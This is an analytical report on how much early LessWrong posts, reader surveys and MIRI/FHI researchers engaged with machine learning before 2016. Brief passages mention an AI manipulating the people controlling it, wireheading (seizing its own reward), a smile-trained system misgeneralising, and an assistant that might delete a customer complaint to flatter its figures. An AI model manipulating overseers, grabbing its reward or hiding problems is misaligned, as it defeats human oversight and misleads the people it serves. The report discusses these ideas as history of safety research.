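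Adding Alex Altair's long explanation of Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor inside AIXI, brings the total to seven, or 3 percent on the wide count. Most of these articles explain existing ideas, so the narrow share is close to zero unless clear explanations of standard methods count as analysis. The wiki page is also far from complete. It lists only 8 of the 50 posts from the December 2012 sample and seems to cover mainly the more selective of the site's two sections at the time.

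### Two weeks of posts

A better way to estimate a share is to look at every post from a set period. The archive page LessWrong (2012) shows 50 posts from 27 November to 3 December 2012, and the page for 5 to 13 January 2015 shows another 50. The table classifies the posts by their titles.

| Subject | Late 2012 | January 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0 | 0 |
| AI | 2 | 6 |
| Decision theory and logic | 2 | 2 |
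| Reruns of old posts | 6 | 0 |
| Meetups | 10 | 14 |
| Site news, surveys and regular threads | 8 | 7 |
| Everything else | 22 | 21 |
| All | 50 | 50 |

The last group is very mixed. In one week of January 2015, it included posts on diets, Bitcoin, terrorism, the Big Bang and polyamory. The AI posts that week included two instalments of a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a notice of an open letter on research priorities, and two posts by Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Fallenstein and Soares of MIRI wrote the two posts on decision theory and logic. At least half of the eight posts on AI, decision theory and logic came from MIRI or FHI staff or discussed an FHI book.

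Some posts are hard to classify from their titles. One of Armstrong's posts, about an agent that updates its values, probably belongs in the middle count. His other post is about a simple AI that manipulates the people controlling it. A post from the 2012 week defines "wireheading", which is when an agent seizes control of its own reward. Counting all three would give 3 percent. *Exams and Overfitting* uses a machine learning term for when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, but the title suggests that the post is about school.

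At least six of the 16 tagged posts, such as *Magical Categories* and *Selling Nonapples*, discuss machine learning but have titles that give no sign of it.

If a fraction p of all posts were about machine learning, the chance of finding none among n random posts would be (1 − p)^n. With p at 2 percent and n at 50, that chance is 36 percent, so one week without a machine learning post is weak evidence that such posts were rare. With p at 3 percent and n at 100, it is about 5 percent. Two such weeks are therefore reasonable evidence that fewer than 3 percent of posts were visibly about machine learning, or fewer than about 5 percent after allowing for titles that don't make the subject clear.

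Even that is too confident, because two weeks of consecutive posts are not a random sample. People write posts in series, so a sample from one week can include several by the same person. Royf's first two posts, for example, both appeared around the end of July 2012.

The sample is too small to compare with MIRI's and FHI's shares of AI work. Excluding reruns, the two weeks have only 12 posts on AI, decision theory and logic. None of the 12 is about machine learning, but that is compatible with a true share of up to 22 percent, which is as high as FHI's share on the wide count.

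### Sorting posts by software

A program could analyze all the posts instead of a sample. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues downloaded every LessWrong post except those tagged as events. They give the total as 28,252 in one place and 28,259 in another. They used these posts only as a baseline, and sorted by subject only the research on AI alignment (how to get AI systems to do what people want) from the preprint server arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong that opened in 2018.

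They first gave each item's title and abstract to a language model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Forum posts often lack an abstract, so they used the first few paragraphs instead.

They then grouped the embeddings with k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centres, here five, and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its texts and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers named the groups themselves after checking who had written most in each and which words were common.

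Their largest group, with 988 of 3,201 articles, was "alignment foundations", which covers theoretical work of the kind MIRI did. The other four were about agents trained mostly by reinforcement learning, tools such as language models, human values, and governance. The foundations group was also the earliest, and Kirchner and colleagues call it the historical origin of the field. This agrees with MIRI's publication list, where logic and decision theory made up more than half of the articles for 2013 to 2015. The two sources are only partly independent, though, because the most prolific authors in the foundations group include Armstrong and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant.

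None of this shows what share of LessWrong posts were about machine learning. The researchers didn't sort the LessWrong posts, and the texts they sorted are all about AI, so they leave out most of what people wrote on the forum. There were also fewer than 20 such texts a year as late as 2017. The groups don't separate machine learning from other work either. A theorem about an ideal value learner and an experiment with a trained one could both be in the group on human values, and the researchers warn that articles in one group may use quite different methods.

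Someone could use the collected posts to measure the share directly, by training a classifier on a few hundred hand-sorted ones. The classifier would have to be very accurate, because the subject is rare. Suppose 300 of 10,000 posts are about machine learning, and the classifier finds 80 percent of them but also wrongly includes 5 percent of the others. It would return 240 correct posts and 485 wrong ones, so the share would look like 7 percent instead of 3. Later work hasn't measured the share for these years. *From Paperclips to Bombs* analyses 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk, but only from the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

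### What readers noticed

Posts on AI, decision theory and logic drew a small share of the comments in both weeks. In the January 2015 week, the eight posts on these subjects were 16 percent of the total and received 14 percent of the points, but only 7 percent of the comments. Together they had 156 comments, fewer than the 208 on a single post asking for cheap ways to buy a better life. In the 2012 week, the four such posts got 4 percent of the comments. That week's six reruns, from an old debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might overtake people, drew nine comments in total.

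LessWrong's 50 highest-scoring posts of 2012 include several on AI. A critique of MIRI by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, ranks third, with 330 points and 1,274 comments. Altair's explanation of Solomonoff induction ranks fifteenth, with 163 points, so readers were willing to work through a long technical post about an ideal learner. None of the 50 is about a learning method in use at the time. The lowest-ranked post has 101 points, so none of royf's or Steinhardt's posts scored higher than that.

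Searching these titles for machine learning terms would be misleading. *The Power of Reinforcement* (172 points) is about using rewards to change people's behaviour. *Backward Reasoning Over Decision Trees* (167 points) is part of a series on game theory, though a decision tree is also a common machine learning model.

Scores are also a poor record of what people liked at the time, because readers can still vote on old posts. A post on attractiveness had 36 points in an earlier copy of LessWrong's archive for January 2015 and 47 in a later one. Comments are better evidence, since each has a date.

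### Yudkowsky on neural networks

Yudkowsky's seven tagged posts drew 519 comments, compared with 349 for the nine later ones by other people. His were among the posts that LessWrong recommended to newcomers, so they probably shaped what many readers thought about machine learning. In most of them, he brought up the subject to criticise how other people thought about it.

*The "Outside the Box" Box* (2007) uses neural networks as an example of stale thinking. Yudkowsky wrote that when people outside AI try to come up with a revolutionary idea, nearly all of them think of neural networks, which were decades old by then. He returned to the example a year later in *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, where "connectionist" means based on neural networks. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* summarizes the post's argument that logical and connectionist AI are just two of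 many possible designs, and the rerun received no comments.

Yudkowsky also drew a lesson about AI safety from the history of neural networks. It took 17 years to get from perceptrons, an early type with one layer of adjustable weights, to backpropagation, the standard way of training several layers. If a fairly simple piece of mathematics could take that long, he thought, nobody should put off work on making AI safe just because AI was 30 years away.

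People still disagree about what he expected from neural networks. His defenders say he was only attacking the bad inference that a program resembling the brain in one respect will share its intelligence. He did write that thirty years without real AI proved nothing in particular. His critics reply that he wouldn't have written so scornfully about neural networks if he had thought they would probably work. The critics' reading of his expectations is more natural, though the defenders are right about his explicit argument. Either way, the post belongs in the wide count, because almost nothing would be left of it without neural networks. A newcomer who read it in 2010 would have learned that neural networks existed but would have had little reason to study them.

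*Magical Categories* (2008) is more relevant to AI safety. Bill Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, then making happiness their goal. Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained on pictures of smiling people might rate huge numbers of tiny smiling faces just as highly, since its examples wouldn't distinguish the two. He also told the story of the tank detector. Soares made the same case in *The Value Learning Problem* seven years later, so MIRI's main worry about learning systems goes back at least to 2008.

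*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) comes closest to the narrow rule, because it analyses a standard learning method. Suppose n experts each predict daily whether it will rain. The algorithm gives every expert a weight of 1, follows the side with more total weight, and then halves the weight of each expert who was wrong. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes the total is at most n(3/4)^M. An expert who has made m mistakes has a weight of 2^−m, which can't be more than the total, so M is at most 2.41(m + log₂ n). With 16 experts, the best of whom is wrong 10 times, the algorithm makes at most 33 mistakes.

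If the algorithm instead follows one expert at random each day, choosing in proportion to the weights, the limit in this example drops to about 19 mistakes on average. Yudkowsky argued that randomness had not made the algorithm smarter. The limits assume the worst case, in which an opponent arranges the weather to defeat the algorithm, and random choices help only because the opponent can't predict them. This technical argument about a method in use drew 96 comments. He published nothing else with the tag after November 2008.

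### Deep learning in 2015

Four of the nine later posts appeared between April and July 2015. Sotala's first post on concept safety, in April, develops the idea of humanlike concepts from his workshop paper. It led to a long exchange between Jacob Cannell and the computer scientist Paul Christiano.

Some of Sotala's evidence came from machine learning applied to brain scans. In a 2011 experiment, Shinkareva and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while they looked at names or drawings of tools and dwellings. They trained a classifier on the responses of all but one participant to the words, then used it to sort the remaining person's responses to the drawings. It did better than chance for 8 of the 12 participants, so different people's brains seem to represent tools and dwellings in fairly similar ways. Sotala wrote three more posts in the series, on subjects such as what to do if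 an AI develops concepts that people don't have. The second drew only seven comments.

The most popular of the tagged posts is Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), which received nearly half of the comments on the nine posts. It is partly a criticism of LessWrong. Cannell wrote that Yudkowsky's Sequences depend on a theory from evolutionary psychology called evolved modularity. According to that theory, the mind is a collection of specialised programs, such as one for recognising faces and another for choosing mates, and genes specify most of the detail. Cannell argued that the brain instead has a general learning system, and that nearly everything else in an adult mind is learned.

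Cannell's best evidence came from rewiring experiments. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the features of a visual area, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues process the echoes largely in areas that other people use for vision. Cannell added that genes hold too little information to describe a large brain's wiring in detail, so it would be easier for them to specify a learning rule and repeat the same circuit many times.

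He saw the success of deep learning as further support. Simple learning methods with fast hardware had recently beaten hand-designed systems at recognising images and speech, and a single program had learned to play many Atari games. He concluded that general AI would probably resemble the brain, and that its character would depend mostly on its training data. He therefore saw "control over training" as the natural way to make it safe. He proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds without computers, where they wouldn't know they were in a simulation, and moving only the well-behaved designs to more realistic worlds.

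He also thought there might not be much time. One graphics card could train a network with about 10 billion connections, and the brain has about 100 trillion, so matching it on this crude measure would take 10,000 cards. A large organisation might soon be able to afford that.

The main critic, who posted as V_V, replied that specialised areas are in nearly the same places in everyone's brain. A general learner ought to arrange them differently each time, as a neural network does when retrained from a new random start. People who lose the ability to recognise faces after brain damage often never fully recover it, although a general learner should be able to move the task elsewhere. A newborn horse can run within hours. V_V also doubted that deep learning revealed much about brains, because it needed millions of labelled examples where a person needs few, and because people had claimed that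 every fashionable AI technique was how the brain works.

Cannell answered that each area's position follows from its connections, and that patients recover from strokes by slowly relearning what they lost. Another reader pointed out that the rewiring experiments had only exchanged one sense for another. Nobody had turned a movement area into a hearing area, so the brain might have a few general types of region instead of one. Cannell accepted that the brain wasn't purely a universal learner, and the reader accepted that it was closer to one than they had thought. Both concessions seem fair, since the experiments count against extreme evolved modularity but don't show that almost everything is learned.

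Some of the discussion was about neural networks themselves. One reader brought up images that look like noise to people but that a vision program confidently identifies as an object such as a baseball. Another explained how to make one by changing each pixel of a picture very slightly in whichever direction raises the program's confidence. Readers then argued about whether human vision has the same weakness. At least a few people on the forum were following current research closely in 2015.

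Cannell's forecast has held up better than most from that time. General AI systems did come from large neural networks, and their training data shapes much of what they do, although the first ones learned mainly from text rather than from experience in a simulated world. His post had little visible influence on other posts on LessWrong at first. Of the posts there that link to it, one is from July 2015 and the rest are from 2019 or later.

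## What LessWrong readers did for a living

About 3 percent of the LessWrong readers who answered surveys between 2011 and 2014 listed AI as their field. About twelve times as many worked in other parts of computing, and around two in five were students. The published results don't report machine learning separately. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how much readers in AI and other readers wrote on the forum, which would matter most to the dispute.

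### The answers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the forum's best-known writers, ran the surveys listed on LessWrong's *Surveys* page for 2009 and every year from 2011 to 2014. His 2009 results, from 166 people, don't include occupations. The table gives the main answers for the other four years, taken from *2011 Survey Results* through *2014 Survey Results*.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
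|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 |
| AI | 43 (3.9%) | 39 (3.3%) | 47 (2.9%) | 42 (2.8%) |
| Other academic computing | not separate | 72 (6.1%) | 107 (6.5%) | 106 (7.1%) |
| Practical computing | not separate | 344 (29.0%) | 505 (30.9%) | 477 (31.7%) |
| All computing except AI | 366 (33.6%) | 416 (35.1%) | 612 (37.4%) | 583 (38.8%) |
| Mathematics | 15 (1.4%) | 109 (9.2%) | 139 (8.5%) | 121 (8.1%) |
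| Students | 470 (43.1%) | 476 (40.2%) | 661 (40.4%) | 553 (36.8%) |
| Highest degree a bachelor's | 400 (36.7%) | 438 (37.0%) | 554 (33.9%) | 555 (36.9%) |
| Highest degree a master's | 175 (16.1%) | 192 (16.2%) | 323 (19.7%) | 278 (18.5%) |
| PhD | 65 (6.0%) | 71 (6.0%) | 90 (5.5%) | 105 (7.0%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts, because a few of the printed ones are wrong. In 2014, for example, Alexander listed 104 engineers out of 1,503 people as 6.1 percent, but the correct figure is 6.9 percent. The 2012 percentages are out of 1,185, the number of people his tables add up to.

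The jump in mathematicians between 2011 and 2012 almost certainly comes from a change in the categories. Alexander reported 174 people in the "hard sciences" in 2011, probably including many mathematicians. He listed statisticians separately in 2011 (14 people) and 2013 (23), but not in the other two years.

The number of respondents in AI hardly moved, even though the surveys grew and the field was expanding quickly after 2012. But a count of around 43 can vary by a dozen or so through chance, so a rise of a third among readers could have gone unnoticed. The fall in the share from 3.9 to 2.8 percent could also be due to chance. The four groups of respondents overlap too, since about half of the people who answered in 2014 had taken an earlier survey.

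In 2014 the median age of respondents was 26, and a quarter were 22 or under. About 28 percent had no degree, while 25 percent had a master's or a PhD. Some of the students would have gone into machine learning later, which these figures wouldn't show.

The next survey, in 2016, is a poor guide to the earlier readership because its organisers aimed it at the "diaspora", people who had moved from LessWrong to related blogs and groups. It had 3,083 respondents. A change in any profession's share between 2014 and 2016 could be due to the different audience.

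### How far to trust the 2.8 percent

If the 1,503 people in 2014 had been a random sample of all readers, a range of about two standard errors either side of the 2.8 percent share would run from 2.0 to 3.6 percent. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 0.43 percentage points.

But the formula doesn't account for respondents choosing themselves. Suppose that 40 percent of readers outside AI answered, but only 20 percent of those in AI. The 42 respondents in AI would then represent 210 readers and the other 1,461 about 3,650, so the true share would be 5.4 percent. If people in AI were instead twice as likely as others to answer, the true share would be 1.4 percent. Both figures are outside the range for sampling error, and more responses wouldn't help unless the new respondents differed from the existing ones.

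There is no direct evidence about which way this bias ran. Many active users certainly didn't respond. In 2012 a LessWrong user counted 1,390 accounts that had written at least ten comments, but only about 620 of that year's respondents said they had ever written a comment or a post. Some of the missing users had probably left the site. Alexander also had friends who were closely involved in the community but hadn't heard of the survey until he told them, because they spent their time in the chat channel or at meetups. If the people who worked on AI were mostly in those groups, the surveys undercounted them.

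The surveys were also long and sometimes odd. In 2014 Alexander asked people to measure their fingers to see whether the ratio of two finger lengths correlated with personality and political views. One regular respondent missed that year's survey because he had no scanner at home and kept forgetting to use one at his university. Busy people might well have given up on the survey, whether they were researchers, programmers or lawyers.

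### What the AI category included

AI and machine learning overlapped a good deal in 2014, but they were different categories. Someone who worked on automated planning or theorem proving could correctly choose AI without fitting anything to data, and a statistician who fitted models every day might choose mathematics.

The wording of the options probably led many people who used machine learning to choose something other than "Computers (AI)". In 2014 people could choose "Computers (AI)", "Computers (other academic)" or "Computers (practical)". The word "other" implies that AI was an academic subject, so an engineer who trained spam filters or recommendation systems at a company had good reason to choose "practical". If one in twenty of the 477 people who chose "practical" did such work, counting them would add 24 people and bring the total to 4.4 percent. If one in ten did, the total would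 be 6 percent. These fractions are guesses, but even small ones change the total by more than the sampling error.

On the other hand, the 42 people who chose AI in 2014 may overstate how many worked in it, because many of them may have been studying it. At least 1,443 people named a profession that year, but at most 950 respondents were not students. So at least 493 of the 553 students must have named one too, presumably the subject they were studying or hoped to work in. Alexander's later *SSC Survey*, for readers of his blog Slate Star Codex, explicitly asks in which area people "work or study". If students were as common among those who chose AI as in the whole survey, about 15 of the 42 were students.

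That would leave about 27 people working in AI, not all of them on machine learning, plus an unknown number of programmers who used machine learning at work. Judging by the 2014 answers, roughly 1 to 6 percent of respondents did machine learning in some form, and the share who did machine learning research was more likely in the lower part of that range.

None of these surveys measured what people knew, though in 2012 Alexander asked whether respondents could solve the Schrödinger equation, and 175 said they could. He wanted to see whether they were more likely to believe in a particular interpretation of quantum mechanics, and they weren't. A similar question about training a classifier would have been useful for this report. The earliest survey of readers' technical knowledge that LessWrong lists is from July 2019.

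### Readers and writers

Most of the people who took the surveys wrote little or nothing on the forum.

| Participation in 2014 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read without an account | 528 | 35.1% |
| Had an account but had never written anything | 221 | 14.7% |
| Had only commented | 419 | 27.9% |
| Had posted in Discussion, the less selective section | 207 | 13.8% |
| Had posted in Main | 102 | 6.8% |

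Half of the respondents had never written anything on LessWrong, and only 309, or 21 percent, had written a post. The number who had posted in Main was 102 in the 2012 survey, 103 in 2013 and 102 in 2014. The extra respondents in the later surveys were mostly readers and commenters.

Karma, the points users earn when others vote for what they write, was even more concentrated. In 2014 the mean was 556 points but the median was zero, and only a quarter of people had more than 155. Of the 1,141 people who completed the survey's quiz properly, 127 had at least 1,000 points, according to a reanalysis of the answers.

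If the 42 people in AI took part at the same rate as everyone else, about 21 of them had never written anything. Around 9 had written a post, and 3 of those had posted in Main. Even if all 9 worked on machine learning, they were a small group on a site with roughly 2,000 posts a year. Posts about machine learning would probably have been about this scarce without any hostility to the subject.

### The missing comparison

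That calculation assumes that people in AI behaved like other readers. They might have written far more, because the forum's founder was writing about their subject, or they might have read a few posts and left. Alexander asked about both profession and participation, so comparing the answers would show whether the assumption holds for the people who responded.

Nobody appears to have published that comparison, though people have run many others on the same data. None of the titles on LessWrong's list of surveys and analyses suggests it. The closest is a comment on the 2011 results. Its author combined karma, time in the community and how much of Yudkowsky's Sequences each person had read into one measure of ties to LessWrong. Among 822 respondents, those with stronger ties were more likely to consider unfriendly AI the likeliest cause of a global catastrophe, more likely to be atheists and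 less likely to prefer monogamy. But the author skipped some background questions because they had too many categories to interpret easily, and the results don't include profession.

Alexander used the profession answers in 2014 to check whether people in mathematical professions had unusual finger ratios, and found that they didn't. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* compares professions by interest in cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. People who worked with computers were more interested than most, and people in biology, neuroscience and statistics were less interested.

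Comparing karma across professions would take little work, because the raw answers to every survey from 2009 to 2014 are public, except those of people who asked for privacy. A commenter on the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* loaded that year's file and broke down sexual orientation by gender with three lines of code.

A single year's result might still be inconclusive, because so few people were in AI. Alexander removed 73 people from the 2014 file, which probably leaves about 40 in AI. If they were typical, about 8 would have written a post, but chance could easily make it anything from 4 to 13, so only a number outside that range would be good evidence of a difference. Average karma would be even less informative, because a few very active people have most of the karma. The 40 would need to average about 1,230 points, more than twice the overall mean, before one could rule out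 luck with any confidence. It would be better to compare how many of them had more than 155 points.

Combining 2012, 2013 and 2014 would bring the number in AI to about 128, though some people would appear two or three times. An analysis would also need to account for how long each person had been on the site, since karma builds up over time.

If 17 of the 42 turned out to have written posts, twice the usual rate, they would make up 5.5 percent of everyone who had posted, rather than 2.8 percent. This would support defenders who say that people from the field took part. But posts about machine learning were so rare that these people would have been writing mainly about something else, perhaps because readers weren't interested in their work or because they worked in other branches of AI.

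If the 42 respondents in AI posted at the usual rate, the critics' picture of the forum would be roughly right, but simply because few people in AI were there. A much lower rate would reflect worse on LessWrong. If only 2 of the 42 had posted, those who knew most about AI would have been reading the arguments without joining in. They might have found the discussion too far from their work to be worth correcting, or worried about what colleagues would think. The survey answers couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

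### What the figures mean for the dispute

LessWrong was known for its warnings about AI, but very few of its readers worked on AI. In 2014, practical programmers outnumbered those who did by eleven to one, and mathematicians outnumbered them by almost three to one. People also seldom came to the site through the field. In 2014, 385 respondents had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, and in 2011 only one person had heard of it in a class. Of the 2014 respondents, 669, or 45 percent, had read at least about three quarters of the Sequences. For many of them, Yudkowsky's posts from 2007 and 2008 may have been their main reading about neural networks.

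A defender can answer that 3 percent is very high compared with the general public. The same share of the American workforce in 2014 would have been over four million people, far more than worked in AI. AI was also well represented among the forum's computer scientists. If everyone who chose AI was in academic computing, as the wording of the options suggests, they made up 28 percent of that group in 2014. LessWrong was a forum about reasoning, and most of its readers weren't especially worried about AI. When Alexander asked in 2014 which catastrophe was most likely, 16 percent of respondents chose unfriendly AI and 21 percent chose an engineered pandemic. One wouldn't expect a general forum like that to have many specialists in any one subject.

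The defender has the stronger case that LessWrong's readers were not unusually ignorant of AI. They almost certainly knew more about it than most educated people, and the hundreds of programmers and mathematicians among them could have learned machine learning fairly quickly. But the critics object to people who presented themselves as experts on the dangers of AI, and knowing more than the general public is a low standard for them.

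The surveys of LessWrong readers are weak evidence about the people who set research agendas. MIRI had only three full-time researchers at the end of 2014, so the survey percentages would have been almost the same whether or not they responded. An institute's readers could also work in machine learning while its researchers published only on logic, or the other way round.

MIRI regarded LessWrong as an important place to find recruits, and according to the surveys, at least 42 readers were working in AI or studying it in 2014, fourteen times the number of people on MIRI's research staff. Some were undergraduates, and many of the others may not have wanted the job or been suitable for it. But MIRI could have started with these readers if it had wanted to hire people with a background in machine learning.

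## Were the people who worked on machine learning central?

Defenders of the early AI safety community often answer its critics with a list of names. Of ten people who tend to appear on it, six were central by the end of 2015, if "central" loosely means that MIRI or FHI had paid them to do research or that the community had read them widely. None of the ten ran either institute, wrote MIRI's agenda or controlled MIRI's money. Those whose research was closest to ordinary machine learning, such as Shane Legg at DeepMind and David Krueger in Montreal, mostly worked furthest from MIRI and FHI.

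### Four tests

A person counts as central here if they meet any one of four criteria: MIRI or FHI paid them for research before 2016, even part-time; they helped decide what either institute worked on; they controlled funding; or they had readers. A person meets the readership criterion if Bostrom or MIRI's researchers built on their work, or if one of their LessWrong posts drew an unusually large discussion.

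These tests identify the people everyone would call central. Bostrom, who founded and directed FHI, passes all four, as does Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in June 2015. Yudkowsky easily passes at least three. In the table, "partly" means that the person had some influence of that kind, but over another organisation or to a limited extent.

| Person | Position in late 2015 | Post | Agenda | Money | Readers |
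|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | Moving from FHI to a grantmaker | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Paul Christiano | PhD student, Berkeley | no | partly | no | yes |
| Jessica Taylor | MIRI researcher since August | yes | no | no | no |
| Owain Evans | FHI researcher | yes | no | no | no |
| Kaj Sotala | Part-time MIRI associate | yes | no | no | partly |
| Jacob Cannell | Independent | no | no | no | yes |
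| Jacob Steinhardt | PhD student, Stanford | no | no | partly | partly |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | no | no | no | partly |
| Bill Hibbard | University of Wisconsin | no | no | no | partly |
| David Krueger | Student, Montreal | no | no | no | no |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI researcher, paid MIRI associate | yes | partly | no | yes |

Armstrong is in the last row because defenders seldom name him, although he has a better claim than most of the others.

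Several of these people became prominent later, though people naturally remember them as having been important all along. Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), and Krueger is now a professor of machine learning, but in 2015 one was a graduate student and the other was a beginner in the field.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano is the hardest person to classify. In May 2015 he was a doctoral student in Berkeley's Theory of Computing Group, according to *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He finished his PhD in 2017 in learning theory, the branch of machine learning that proves how well and how quickly algorithms can learn. In 2014 he presented a paper on an online learning algorithm at a leading conference on theoretical computer science. The paper would pass the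 narrow rule, but it had nothing to do with MIRI.

Christiano was also one of MIRI's main authors. He wrote or co-wrote five of the 53 articles that MIRI lists for 2013 to 2015. Only Fallenstein (18), Soares (13), Yudkowsky (9) and Luke Muehlhauser (6), who directed MIRI before Soares, have more, and all four were on the staff. Christiano's five are all about logic or decision theory, and they make up 17 percent of MIRI's 29 papers on those subjects.

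These papers mattered to MIRI's research. Christiano is the first author of *Definability of "Truth" in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), on how a reasoner can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. It came out just as MIRI was turning to mathematics, and other MIRI authors soon wrote about the same kind of logic. In 2015 he, Fallenstein and Taylor published work on reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that let versions of AIXI reason about one another. MIRI listed this work in *2015 in review* (2016) as one of the year's two significant results on logical uncertainty. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used such oracles in their paper on AIXI, which is in the middle count. Christiano's work therefore contributed to one of MIRI's few papers on idealised learners, though he didn't co-write it.

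None of his five papers is in any of the three counts. He published his thinking about trained systems elsewhere, mostly on his website from late 2014.

In one early proposal he described "approval-directed" agents. For each action open to it, such a program estimates how highly a human overseer would rate that action after thinking about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than pursuing a goal. Suppose an office assistant program finds a customer's complaint and considers sending an apology. It estimates a 90 percent chance that the overseer would rate this 8 out of 10 and a 10 percent chance of a 3, so the expected rating is 7.5. Deleting the complaint might make the office's figures look better, but the program would do so only if it expected the overseer to rate deletion above 7.5.

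Someone could train a program like this with fairly ordinary methods. The overseer would carefully rate a small random sample of its actions, and the program would learn to predict the ratings the others would get. Its predictions might be wrong in situations unlike the sample, and the overseer might not understand a clever action well enough to judge it. Christiano knew about both problems and spent much of the next few years on them. This was research on how to control learned systems, years before they were widely used.

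Christiano and MIRI also disagreed on this point. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares wanted to understand the principles of reasoning well enough to build an AI on them. Christiano thought researchers should also prepare for "messy" AI, which people would find without understanding exactly how it worked, by a process such as gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train a neural network.

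MIRI didn't pay for this research or include it in its publication list. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded Christiano's project on how AI systems could learn what people value. Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000 to the same round of grants, mentioned it together with projects led by Stuart Russell and Owain Evans. MIRI's main FLI grant was for a project on agent foundations led by Fallenstein.

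Christiano was thus central to MIRI as a mathematician, and a critic can't fairly say that MIRI ignored him. He expected advanced AI to be a trained system, yet he worked closely with people who hoped for something else. But this doesn't show that MIRI was working on machine learning. If we credited MIRI with his website, we would also have to credit Berkeley's theory group with MIRI's papers on logic.

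The table marks him as "partly" for the agenda because MIRI's research followed up his mathematical results, not because he chose the agenda's topics. His ideas about trained systems did affect MIRI's plans after the cut-off. One of the eight areas in its 2016 machine learning agenda, on how people can oversee a system more capable than they are, came largely from his work.

### The people the institutes paid

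Dewey does best on the four tests. He was a software engineer before joining FHI in 2012, and his work already had influential readers. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adapted the formula from Dewey's 2011 paper on value learning, and Soares put that paper on MIRI's reading list. Few of the other people listed here so clearly influenced the community's main texts.

Dewey also helped to write an agenda, though for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In its survey of research questions, FLI thanks him, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark for their work on its research priorities document. FLI published that document with a call for proposals in early 2015 and then awarded grants to 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. FHI itself doesn't seem to have had a single plan. In an online discussion in June 2015, Dewey said his impression was that people there typically wanted to keep several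 strategies open because all of them looked very hard.

Later that year Dewey began working with Open Philanthropy on a trial basis. By the time Karnofsky wrote *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Dewey was Open Philanthropy's full-time programme officer for AI risk, with a real say over grants. At the end of 2015 he was only starting to gain that influence, and it was over Open Philanthropy's money rather than FHI's.

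Dewey's papers from these years are about ideal agents or about reward in general, and none of them passes the narrow rule. As a counterexample, he shows that someone central thought hard about learning machines, but not that anyone central trained or analysed one.

Armstrong comes closer to meeting both conditions. He trained as a mathematician and had been at FHI since 2011, and in 2015 MIRI also made him a paid associate. He wrote or co-wrote five articles on MIRI's list up to 2015, including *Corrigibility*, whose subject was one of the six topics in MIRI's agenda. He also posted often on LessWrong. His 2015 paper on a reinforcement learning method is in FHI's narrow count. In June 2015, when someone asked what would happen if MIRI vanished, Soares said that a few people would still work directly on the technical problems, and he named Armstrong and Russell.

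One paper is weak evidence that Armstrong was a machine learning researcher, though. Soares described Armstrong's work as similar to MIRI's, and most of it was. But Armstrong was one of the most established people in the community, and he had taken up standard learning methods before the end of 2015 without needing an outsider to introduce them.

The answer for Taylor depends almost entirely on the cut-off date. She had a master's degree in computer science from Stanford and joined MIRI in August 2015. Both of her papers on MIRI's list for that year are about reflective oracles. She had also been working on an AI that picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best one, and she presented this work in 2016. By mid-2016 she was leading MIRI's machine learning programme, so her entries in a table for that date would be "yes" for both post and agenda.

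Evans had the strongest machine learning background of anyone FHI employed to work on AI safety. He received his doctorate from MIT in 2015, and his work on inferring what people want from flawed decisions accounts for much of FHI's narrow count. But he was new, and when Soares went through who at FHI was working on technical problems, in the same June discussion, he could say only that Evans might be, because they hadn't spoken recently. Soares would have needed to keep track of perhaps a dozen people in the world, so his uncertainty suggests that Evans's research had not yet affected MIRI's thinking.

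In *Diary of a Doomer*, his memoir of these years, Krueger says that Evans went into AI largely because of the risk of human extinction. Krueger says he did the same a couple of years later, and calls himself the second person he knows of to have done so. If that is right, concern about AI risk had led some people to study machine learning by about 2010. One of them brought that training back to FHI only several years later.

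Sotala had a longer history with MIRI than any of the others. He was one of its seven research associates in 2015, when it began paying them after its summer fundraiser. He wrote or co-wrote seven articles on its list from 2010 to 2015, but only the one on concept learning is about how a machine should learn. The subject mattered little to MIRI's plans. In its review of 2015, MIRI said that value learning and related problems had been "low-priority" and had seen no big advances. Both papers it listed under that heading were by Sotala, who worked for it part-time from another country.

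### Advisers and outsiders

Steinhardt was a machine learning researcher who was doing a PhD at Stanford and had published on learning algorithms at the field's main conferences. He also wrote for LessWrong, though his 2012 posts weren't among the year's most popular. FLI gave him a grant in 2015.

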